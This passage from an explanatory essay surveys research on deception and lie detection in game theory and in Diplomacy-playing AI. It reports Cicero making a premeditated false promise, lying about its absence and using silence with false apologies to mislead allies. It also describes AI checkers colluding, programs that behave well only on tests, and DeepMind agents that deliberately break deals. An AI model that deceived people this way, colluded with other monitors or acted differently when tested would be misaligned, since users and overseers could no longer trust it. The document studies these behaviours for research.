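| 3 | 40 percent | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

A level-4 agent would beat everyone here, but its sophistication would subtract 1.8 from its payoff, leaving −0.8. Every attempt at deception works, yet deceivers' net payoffs are no higher than their victims'. If everyone stayed at level 1, they would all net 0, but a single agent who moved up to level 2 would gain 0.4.

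### Where the model is vulnerable

The cooperation result depends heavily on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly when nobody is being deceived. Heller and Mohlin relax this assumption in an extension where each agent sees the other's preferences only with some probability. If that probability is less than one, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't stable, however much payoff agents give up to deceive. An efficient outcome survives only if it is also an equilibrium of the original game, meaning nobody had a reason to deviate from it anyway.

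The model also treats reading others and deceiving them as a single ability. Heller and Mohlin think this is a reasonable approximation because both draw on theory of mind, but it rules out one of the cases that matter most here, in which an agent becomes much better at detecting lies without becoming a better liar.

A critic might also object that victims never learn to discount deceivers' stories. A deceiver can convince its victim that it will do something no agent in the population ever does. Heller and Mohlin reply that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar ones to learn how reliable they are. They expect cooperation to remain stable if deception is less powerful, but they leave a model with Bayesian victims to future work.

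The mathematics depends little on the false belief. Heller and Mohlin describe another interpretation, suggested by a referee, in which the levels are social castes and the higher-caste player sometimes dictates what the lower-caste player does. The model is therefore as much about what a player gives up to gain power over another as it is about deception.

The efficiency result assumes that agents' preferences depend only on what both players do, not on the other player's type. If preferences can also depend on type, and deception is costly enough, almost any outcome can be stable, including inefficient ones.

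### A detector that lets lies through

Better detection doesn't steadily reduce the share of lies that succeed. In the earlier example where France couldn't commit to a policy, a detector that caught 60 percent of lies made England trust promises it would otherwise have ignored, so some lies got through. The same can happen when the detector also raises false alarms.

Suppose 60 of England's 100 potential partners are honest and 40 are liars, so without a detector England trusts nobody. A detector that catches 60 percent of lies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest partners leaves 54 honest partners and 16 liars unflagged. About 77 percent of unflagged partners (54/70) are then honest, which satisfies the trust rule, so England trusts them and 40 percent of lies now succeed. The table uses the same payoffs as before.

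| Detection rate | Unflagged partners who are honest | Lies that succeed | England's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 73 percent | None | 0 |
| 60 percent | 77 percent | 40 percent | 12 |
| 75 percent | 84 percent | 25 percent | 48 |
| 90 percent | 93 percent | 10 percent | 84 |

The jump comes at a detection rate of 55 percent, where unflagged partners become just reliable enough to trust. England is better off beyond that point, even though some lies now work. But if the detector also flagged 25 percent of honest partners, catching 60 percent of lies would leave unflagged partners only 74 percent reliable, and England would go back to trusting nobody.

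These figures are for a fixed share of liars, but partners may change their behaviour when the detector improves. Suppose a partner that England trusts earns 1 by being honest and 3 by lying. If England trusts everyone the detector doesn't flag, honest partners average 0.9. Liars average 1.2 when the detector catches 60 percent of lies, so more partners turn to lying. Once more than about 43 percent are liars, England stops trusting anyone. But when the detector catches 90 percent of lies, liars average only 0.3, and partners have a reason to become honest. With these payoffs, the detector has to catch more than 70 percent of lies for honest partners to average more than liars.

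### Paying to look

If liars disappear, checking for them seems a waste of money, but if nobody checks, lying becomes worthwhile again. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this problem in games where one agent can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do.

In their example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect and declines, so neither makes anything.

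Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant. There is an equilibrium in which Bobble makes it defect 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Alice makes $16,250 on average either way:

- Blind trust: 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = 16,250
- Simulation: 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = 16,250

Bobble also does equally well with either choice, because defecting earns it $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average. About 1.2 percent of all encounters end in a successful defection.

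If simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. She has to simulate just often enough to stop Bobble from preferring defection, and Bobble's temptation to defect doesn't depend on what simulation costs her. So cheaper simulation reduces deception without making Alice simulate more often. Above $20,000, simulation isn't worth it for Alice, and she walks away. She may also walk away when simulation is cheap, because in another equilibrium Bobble nearly always defects and Alice doesn't simulate.

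Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating a player takes few enough resources, it makes a better outcome possible for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. Simulation can do harm in other games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In some other games, even the simulator can lose, as in this one, where England's payoff is listed first.

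| | France plays left | France plays right |
|---|---|---|
| England plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| England plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

France does better playing left whatever England plays, so England plays down and gets 2. But if France expects England to simulate it, France can choose right, knowing that England will see this and play up. England then gets 1 and France gets 2. Because England can see France's choice, France can commit to it. This equilibrium, which is worse for England, exists even when simulation is free and voluntary. If someone paid England to simulate, the better one would disappear.

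When cooperation depends on a secret, both players can lose if one can simulate the other. Suppose two people consider starting a business in which one of them would keep the profits behind a four-letter password. The partner wouldn't risk guessing it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if the partner can easily simulate the password's owner, they can learn the password and steal the money. The owner foresees this and never agrees to the business.

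These results assume that simulation reveals even the outcome of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so Alice can learn how often a program will cooperate, but not whether it will cooperate this time.

In their version of the game, Alice and Bob each gain 20 if Bob's program cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the program reduces Alice's payoff by 2. If Bob's program always cooperated, Bob could change it to cooperate 99 percent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. Bob can keep lowering the rate to 83.3 percent, where trusting the program earns Alice nothing on average. But then simulating would leave her with a loss, so she doesn't simulate, and the players are in the same position as they were without simulation.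 The prosecutor made the same kind of calculation when incriminating as many innocent people as the judge would tolerate.

Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially, with less to gain and less to lose. Suppose that under partial trust, each of them gains 10 if the program cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. If the program cooperated less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice would switch from full to partial trust, which Bob wants to avoid. At 88 percent, she gains nearly 6 on average, enough to make the simulation worthwhile. Unpredictable randomness can also protect cooperation that depends on privacy, since a simulation wouldn't reveal a randomly chosen password.

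### Reading each other's code

Insight becomes fully mutual when each player can read the other's plan. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, an equilibrium of a game where each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move.

A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defection and earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. A false promise is impossible because the code that makes the promise also carries it out. But CliqueBot would defect against an equally cooperative program whose code differs slightly.

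*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs about each other instead. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

If the length limit is high enough, two DupocBots find a proof that they will both cooperate, and so they cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is a statement of this kind, since a proof of it would make both programs cooperate.

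CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, does worse. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because here the expectation of defection is self-fulfilling. Even with complete transparency, the result depends on what each program tries to prove about the other.

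According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. Agents usually know much less about each other than their full code would reveal. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that receive only a partial signal about their opponent. Each program cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

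Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma and found a sharp threshold for cooperation. When programs required 80 percent confidence and the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50 percent confidence needed a signal that removed only 14 percent of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The thresholds were the same or lower when the signal measured similarity in code rather than behaviour. The researchers consider this cooperation dangerous among AI systems meant to check each other, because it would amount to collusion.

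More information doesn't help if a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, transparency doesn't change which outcomes are possible in a pure equilibrium, where neither player picks its program at random. A mimic, for example, might behave well on every test input and defect on others. Kovařík and colleagues' simulations have a similar problem, because the other party might hand over fake source code or change the program after sharing it.

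Tests can still work if the agent can't tell them from the real interaction. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that may face several simulated tests before deployment and can't remember whether it has already faced any. If it acts badly in even one test, it is never deployed. So even an agent that would rather misbehave has a reason to act well most of the time, because any occasion might be a test.

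## Diplomacy against people: what lying gained and lost

Diplomacy combines most of the behaviors in these models. Players guess what the others want, decide whom to trust, and form alliances that at least one side will probably break.

Seven players each control a European power around the start of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn they talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to another player. This makes promises valuable, but no rule enforces them. A player who captures 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a turn limit and players score according to the centres they hold.

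Researchers like Diplomacy because many of the players' promises are about specific orders, which become public a few minutes later. Anyone can then compare what France said with what France did, which is much harder in ordinary life.

But Diplomacy encourages deception more than many other settings do. The players compete for a fixed number of centres, so anyone who wants to win alone must eventually turn on an ally. Lying is an accepted part of the game, so people who would feel bad about it elsewhere may not mind it here. In some online games, players can't see each other's usernames, so a liar's reputation lasts only until the game ends. Other features of the game make lies easier to spot. England faces the same six opponents throughout, sees the whole board, and knows how everyone scores, so it can estimate what France would gain by attacking. A lender or employer rarely knows that much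 about someone making them a promise.

### How often people lie, and how often they notice

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), by Vlad Niculae and colleagues, looks for features of the friendly conversation between two allies that predict whether and when one will betray the other. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), by Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, the study found that the players' language does change before a betrayal. A good enough model of an ally could therefore give some warning. But the change needn't mean that anyone has lied yet. The friendship may just be cooling, and the future traitor may not have decided to betray anyone.

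To study lies directly, *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), by Denis Peskov and colleagues, had senders in twelve games mark each message as true or false when they sent it, and receivers mark whether they thought it was a lie. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, just under 5 percent. Some were false promises about moves, but many others were false excuses, claims of friendship, or remarks that fit no obvious category.

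*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of labels in 24 new games, in which two to four people played against copies of Meta's program Cicero. The people sent each other 2,276 messages and marked 45 of them as lies. The receivers suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45, which gives a detection rate of 11 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. These players were barely better than chance, since flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

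The figures depend on who labels the lies. For four of the games, experts also judged whether messages were lies. Among 1,611 messages sent by people, the senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, but only three were on both lists. The lists differ partly because people often lie about alliances, which no single order contradicts, and partly because people break promises they meant when they made them. In one game, France's player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy.

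Receivers were somewhat better at spotting the lies that experts identified. In a sample of 1,868 messages, they suspected five of those 12 lies and about 15 percent of the other messages. Twelve lies are too few for a firm conclusion, but people may be better at noticing a doubtful promise about a move than a false show of friendship.

### How Cicero predicted people

Cicero was the first program to play full Diplomacy, including the negotiation, about as well as strong human players. It combined a language model with a planner (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

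Cicero's predictions started from an imitation model trained on human games. Given the board and a conversation, the model estimated what a typical person would do next. If England had just promised to withdraw, it would expect England to withdraw more often than if England had refused. But a program that relied on imitation alone would be easy to fool, so Cicero adjusted the predictions by asking what each player stood to gain. It assumed that each player wants to maximise

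expected score − *λ* × (distance from typical human play)

where *λ* sets how closely the player sticks to typical human behaviour. If the other players' actions are held fixed, the probability of an action *a* is then proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

where *τ*(*a*) is the imitation model's estimate and *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw, the imitation model gives a 10 percent chance that England will attack, and attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.1. The planner's estimate then depends on *λ* as follows.

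| *λ* | Estimated chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 23 percent |
| 0.02 | 94 percent |

Cicero predicts what England will do, treating the promise as one piece of evidence, and never decides whether the message is a lie. The prediction depends mostly on the promise when *λ* is large and mostly on England's interests when it is small.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. When England agrees to pull back if France does, Cicero puts the chance of an English retreat at 85 percent and withdraws its own fleet. When England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 percent probability and keeps its defences in place. When England agrees only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies there, because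 leaving would make it too vulnerable.

Cicero then chose the orders that did best against its predictions, with a small bonus for doing what a person would do after the same conversation. It used a smaller *λ* for itself than for the other players, so it was freer to depart from what it had said than it assumed they were.

### How Cicero chose what to say

Cicero based each message on the moves it currently planned to make and on a set of moves for the player it was talking to. It chose that set from the moves the player was reasonably likely to make, picking the ones that helped Cicero most. Its language model was trained to write messages that fit both sets of moves. For this training, the designers needed to know which moves each message in the human games was about. They inferred these with a second model, which they trained only on conversations where a lie detector found no sign of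 lying about orders.

Filters then removed nonsense and messages that didn't match the planned moves. Another filter predicted how everyone would play after each possible message and dropped any message that would make Cicero's plan less successful. Without this filter, a program that described its plans honestly might tell England where it was about to attack.

Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. It could therefore make a promise that matched its current plan, receive a message from Germany a minute later, and break the promise.

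Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiations, without telling the opponents which games included a program. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game, and no messages during the games showed that players had recognised it as a program.

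Cicero's designers favored honesty partly for practical reasons. Messages that match a player's plans make it easier to coordinate with allies, and a player caught lying loses trust it needs later. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Cicero did well while being "largely honest and helpful", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. So a program can beat most people in the league without lying at every opportunity. But Cicero was also very good at tactics, and the league didn't include a version that was free to lie, so the results don't show whether honesty helped or hurt it.

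### Did Cicero lie?

A member of the Cicero team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that the program sometimes changed its planned moves but did "not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Park and colleagues read the transcripts and disagreed. Their best evidence is the promise to England described earlier, which Cicero made after agreeing with Germany to attack.

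Cicero and Germany were already planning to invade the North Sea when Cicero promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to invade. Because the plan came before the promise, a change of mind can't explain the deception. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Two features of Cicero's design could have let such a promise through. Cicero matched its messages to its planned orders for the current turn, but for later turns it only imitated what people would do, and a promise to defend England in case of an invasion may concern later turns. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan also caught only 65 percent of them in a test. Neither would make the promise honest by Park and colleagues' behavioural definition.

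Other cases are harder to classify. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero may have made the agreement sincerely and dropped it when its predictions changed. Its explanation isn't much evidence either way. Bakhtin and colleagues say their method gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions, so it may just have produced what a person would say in that position.

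Cicero also told at least one lie that had nothing to do with its moves. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Matching messages to planned moves does not prevent this kind of lie.

Park and colleagues chose these examples because they were deceptive, so the examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not that it often did.

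### Silence instead of a lie

Cicero also misled people by going silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it often stopped talking to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. The language model would write honest messages about the plan, and the filter would reject all of them because sending any of them would hurt Cicero.

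On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say something similar after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well. Players often treated the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, with Cicero now in a better position. The excuse worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same player.

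The silence counts as strategic deception when it keeps an ally believing that the alliance is intact. Cicero's model of its listeners made this possible, because the filter predicted how people would react to the truth. A designer who only stops a program from stating false plans may therefore push it towards saying nothing. But the deception also depends on the victims modelling Cicero poorly. If they knew that it usually went quiet before doing something unwelcome, its silence would warn them.

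Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, another of Meta's programs, in a version of the game where players can't send messages. He was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, though this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took the support as an offer to cooperate, started working with Diplodocus, and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately attacked and crippled him.

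If the support was a deliberate feint, it deceived an expert without a single false statement. But Diplodocus may have been cooperating until Zijlstra gave it an opening. His account is one player's recollection and doesn't include a record of the program's plans, so we can't tell from it which happened or how often Diplodocus did this.

### When people know they are playing a machine

In the 2024 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players in advance that they would face a program and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled. The players became fairly good at this by the end. They also lied to it more. People marked 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3 percent, compared with 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people, or 2.0 percent. (Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7 and 0.6 percent, but they divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which makes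 the gap look bigger than it was.)

Their explanation is that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. If so, a better model of the listener led to more lies, as the second view predicts. The players were at least partly right, because Cicero didn't consider how a conversation might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. But people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine, and we can't separate the two explanations using the labels.

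People also marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. To see whether this suspicion was justified, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a language-processing program to translate messages into moves, then compared those moves with the orders that followed. They also measured how often a suggestion worked, meaning that the receiver made a suggested move they hadn't originally planned.

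| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken promise | Suggestions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 percent | 21.1 percent |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Cicero to person | 0.8 percent | 10.9 percent |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 percent | 7.0 percent |

By this measure, Cicero broke fewer promises than people did, even though people trusted it less. But the measure is crude. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the broken promises it had flagged were real, and it had missed more than a quarter of those the experts found. It can't detect a lie about an alliance. It also doesn't distinguish between promises that were false from the start and promises the player later abandoned, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Meta and Park et al.

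The right-hand column shows that people were much less successful at changing Cicero's plans than at changing each other's. This suggests a drawback of being hard to fool, since a planner that gives a lot of weight to interests will reject many deceptive proposals but may also reject honest ones. Cicero was also less persuasive than people were, perhaps partly because they were suspicious of it.

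Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. For every country, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than the people who played that country. Its tactics probably explain most of this success. In separate games among copies of Cicero, those that could send meaningful messages did no better, within the margin of error, than those that sent random ones. People lied to Cicero more than they lied to each other and still usually lost, but the study doesn't show what individual lies gained them.

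### Checking the offer as well as the words

If people rarely notice lies by reading messages, they might do better by asking whether an offer is too good to be true. A 2025 paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues describes a detector that does this through counterfactual reasoning. It translates a proposal into moves, then uses Cicero's estimates of each player's future score to compare what would happen if the players acted differently.

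The detector calculates three numbers. The bait is how much the target would gain by accepting the proposal if the sender kept its side of the deal. The switch is how much the target would lose if it accepted and the sender then did something else. The edge is how much the sender would gain from the target accepting while the sender followed its alternative plan.

Suppose France promises to support England's attack. As before, England gains 2 if it attacks and France is honest, loses 6 if France is lying, and gets 0 if it stays at home. France gains 3 by invading after England's forces have left, and nothing by invading while they are at home. The three numbers are then:

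- Bait: 2 − 0 = 2
- Switch: 2 − (−6) = 8
- Edge: 3 − 0 = 3

These numbers measure the temptation to lie, which exists even if France is honest, because many useful alliances leave somebody exposed. The detector therefore combines the numbers with the wording of the message, and a small neural network learns from labelled examples which combinations tend to indicate a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, including 80 lies. They compared it with two methods that used a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. In the first, the model used the messages, the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders to judge whether the sender was being deceptive. In the second, the model checked each predicted order against the conversation, and the method flagged the message if at least half of the orders didn't fit.

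Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the detection rate. The last column is an illustration, calculated as if every message were a promise with the payoffs above and England trusted every message the detector didn't flag.

| Method | Precision | Recall | England's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everything | – | 0 | 1,360 |
| Llama, direct judgement | 0.095 | 0.551 | about 800 |
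| Llama, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | about 1,330 |
| Payoff-based detector | 0.950 | 0.238 | about 1,470 |
| Payoff-based detector, with moves corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | about 1,500 |

The direct method caught more than half of the lies, but it also flagged 412 of the 920 honest messages. With these payoffs, England would do much better by trusting everyone. The payoff-based detector flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its single false alarm was a proposal from Germany to Russia. Germany kept its word, although it could have gained by breaking it.

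The comparison supports part of the first view, that a listener who understands what the speaker stands to gain can see through some lies. Llama had a prediction of the sender's orders, but not of what each player would gain. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it relied too heavily on the predicted orders. A player can have many reasonable moves, so one who departs from the prediction isn't necessarily lying. Because the detector and the Llama methods also differed in their training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payoff information. A larger or newer language model might also do better.

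The detector still missed three-quarters of the lies. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves, so it had no payoffs to compare. It can therefore miss a false excuse or a false declaration of friendship.

Its precision may also be lower in other games, because the training and test messages came from the same small collection. When Wongkamjan and colleagues applied the detector to Meta's much larger collection of games, it flagged 1.4 percent of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73 percent of those they checked. The reviewers compared promises with later orders, so they may have counted some changes of plan as deception. Nobody had labelled all the lies in that collection, so the share the detector missed is unknown.

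None of the players in these tests knew about the detector when they wrote their messages. A liar who did know could make less tempting offers, ask the victim to take a smaller risk, or stick to friendly remarks that don't mention any moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help future systems hide deception better. They haven't yet tested the detector in live games, where England would have to decide how to respond to a warning and France could learn which lies the detector misses.

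## Diplomacy among artificial players: broken agreements and their punishment

Diplomacy programs can play each other tens of thousands of times, so researchers can change how one side responds to a broken promise and count each side's wins. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, using agents that make agreements, break them and punish each other for doing so.

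### How the agents make deals

All the agents use the same two neural networks, which learned from human games and then from further play. One predicts which moves players are likely to make, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. An agent can therefore sample moves for everyone and estimate how good the resulting position next turn would be for each player. The researchers kept the networks fixed throughout, so no agent had better training than another.

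The agents don't negotiate in ordinary language. In one version, two players can agree only to keep the peace for the coming turn. Under this pact, neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. An agent offers peace if its simulations show a better chance of winning with the pact than without it, and the pact takes effect if both offer it.

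In the other version, a deal fixes every move that both players will make next turn, and each player can settle on only one deal. The agents look for the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over having no deal, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. If one deal would raise France's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and England's by 1, while another would raise both by 3, the products are 6 and 9, so the agents prefer the second. They also consider that either player might get a better deal from someone else.

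Kramár and colleagues first made all agreements binding. When deals specified exact moves, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that had the same networks but couldn't communicate. With peace pacts, they won up to 56 percent more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one agent that can't communicate, each negotiator wins about 16 percent of games and the other agent wins about 6 percent.

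### What breaking a deal earns

The researchers then let agents break their deals. A "simple deviator" accepts deals like any other negotiator, then chooses its moves as though it had made none. It doesn't even take into account that its partner will probably keep the deal.

A "conditional deviator" breaks a deal when it expects to do better by breaking it. It simulates the next turn, assuming its partner will keep the deal, and compares its best move overall with the best move that the deal allows. If France expects to win 20 percent of the time by keeping a deal with England and 22 percent of the time by breaking it, France breaks it.

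Simple deviators won significantly more often than the original negotiators, which always kept their deals and expected others to do the same. Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as the original negotiators. A lone player that wins three times as often as each of its six opponents wins a third of all games.

These deviators choose deals exactly as an honest negotiator would and decide whether to break one only after agreeing to it. The partner still forms a false belief about the next turn and the deviator profits from it, so this is deception by Park and colleagues' behavioural definition. But the deviators never propose a deal in order to leave the partner exposed. One that did would probably win even more, so the experiment may understate what a skilled liar could gain from trusting partners.

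### Shunning and punishing

Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of defender. Both behave like honest negotiators until a partner breaks a deal with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. A shunning agent refuses to make any more deals with it. A sanctioning agent also tries to make it lose, by choosing moves that maximise

own chance of winning − *α* × deviator's chance of winning

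where *α* sets how much weight it gives to punishment. The researchers set *α* to 1.

Suppose France has broken a deal with England. England can make a move that leaves it with a 20 percent chance of winning and France with 30 percent, or one that leaves it with 17 percent and France with 20. An ordinary player would choose the first move, but a sanctioning player would choose the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to lower France's by 10.

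The table shows how each type of agent did.

| Match-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Negotiators against silent agents | Negotiators win up to 2.49 times as often with exact deals, or 1.56 times with peace pacts |
| Simple deviators against honest negotiators | Deviators win significantly more often |
| Conditional deviators against honest negotiators | Deviators win two or three times as often |
| Conditional deviators against shunning agents | Deviators have a much smaller advantage, or lose it |
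| Conditional deviators against sanctioning agents | Deviators win much less often when sanctioning agents outnumber them |
| One learned deviator against six sanctioning agents | Deviator wins 1.7 percent more often with peace pacts, or 1.0 percent with exact deals |

Shunning hurts deviators because deals are valuable in this game. But when few players shun them, deviators can find other partners and may still benefit from breaking agreements. Sanctioning is a stronger deterrent because the victim also attacks the deviator.

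### A deviator that learns to wait

A conditional deviator breaks a deal for even a slight advantage, so it usually provokes its victims early in the game. The "learned deviator" in the last row of the table keeps every deal until the gain from breaking one exceeds one threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another. After its first betrayal, it behaves like a conditional deviator.

It measures the danger by taking the smaller of two numbers: the chance that the deviator's strongest partner wins, and the combined chance of the remaining players. If France deviates, and it and its strongest partner, England, each have a 25 percent chance, the danger is 25 percent. If England has only a 5 percent chance, the danger is 5 percent, because England is too weak to do much harm. The danger is also 5 percent if England has a 70 percent chance and France has 25, which leaves 5 percent for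 the other players. England is then so dominant that it probably wants to weaken France anyway, so France loses little by provoking it.

The researchers tried various pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair. The table shows how the deviator behaved with the best thresholds.

| | Peace pacts | Exact deals |
|---|---|---|
| Deals it kept | 99.8 percent | 99.7 percent |
| Average turn when it broke a deal | 82 | 93 |
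| Average length of games with a broken deal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1 percent | 52.6 percent |

The deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a deal, but it waited for favourable positions before doing so and might have won many of those games anyway. Over all games, its advantage was only 1.7 percent. If every game has one winner, it won about 14.5 percent of games, compared with 14.3 percent for an average player.

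The deterrence condition predicts this, because a deviator loses less from punishment when few turns remain or the victim is too weak to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues note that human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game.

### What modelling contributed

Because the agents shared the same networks, we can partly separate the effects of modelling and punishment. Simulating other players' moves helped the negotiators find good deals, and it also helped the conditional deviators exploit partners they expected to keep their word. This fits the second view, since one-sided modelling of the victim increased the gain from betrayal.

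The defenders succeeded by punishing betrayal rather than by detecting lies. They used the same networks as the honest negotiators and trusted every partner that hadn't yet betrayed them, so their model of deviators was no better.

The learned deviator became more honest because it could better estimate how much it would lose by betraying another player. This supports the first view, although here the liar's model improved rather than the victim's. The effect also depends on punishment. Honest negotiators never retaliate, so a deviator that modelled them accurately would have no reason to delay betraying them.

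How effective deception was here depends on which of the three measures is used. Against sanctioning agents, the learned deviator rarely broke a deal and gained very little when it did. But the first time it betrayed a partner, it always deceived that partner.

A defender could also predict betrayals. It has the same networks as the deviator, so it could estimate how much its partner would gain by breaking a deal and refuse deals when that gain is too large. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a similar calculation to detect lies in human games. This might prevent some late betrayals, but the defender would also refuse deals that its partner would have kept, and the deviator could adjust its thresholds in response. None of Kramár and colleagues' defenders does this, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides try to anticipate each other.

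Punishment may also be hard to sustain. A sanctioning agent reduces its own chance of winning, and it has many players to punish when broken deals are common. Agents that can learn might therefore stop punishing or start breaking deals themselves. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could gradually erode as a result.

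Unlike most promise-makers, these agents make precise deals and give public orders, so a defender always notices a broken deal and never punishes an honest partner by mistake.

### Promises that language models break

Promises in ordinary language are vaguer, and it can be hard to tell whether someone broke one deliberately. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. The work came out of AI Diplomacy, a project the media company Every launched partly to find out whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word when competing.

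Duffy and colleagues tracked promises by four models, each playing France in eight games. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out promises and sort them into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support (such as helping another player's units). If GPT-4o found several possible promises, they kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged from France's next orders whether France had kept the promise.

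The table shows the percentage of its promises that each model broke. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are averages of the rates for each type of promise, weighted by how often the model made that type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 | 46 |
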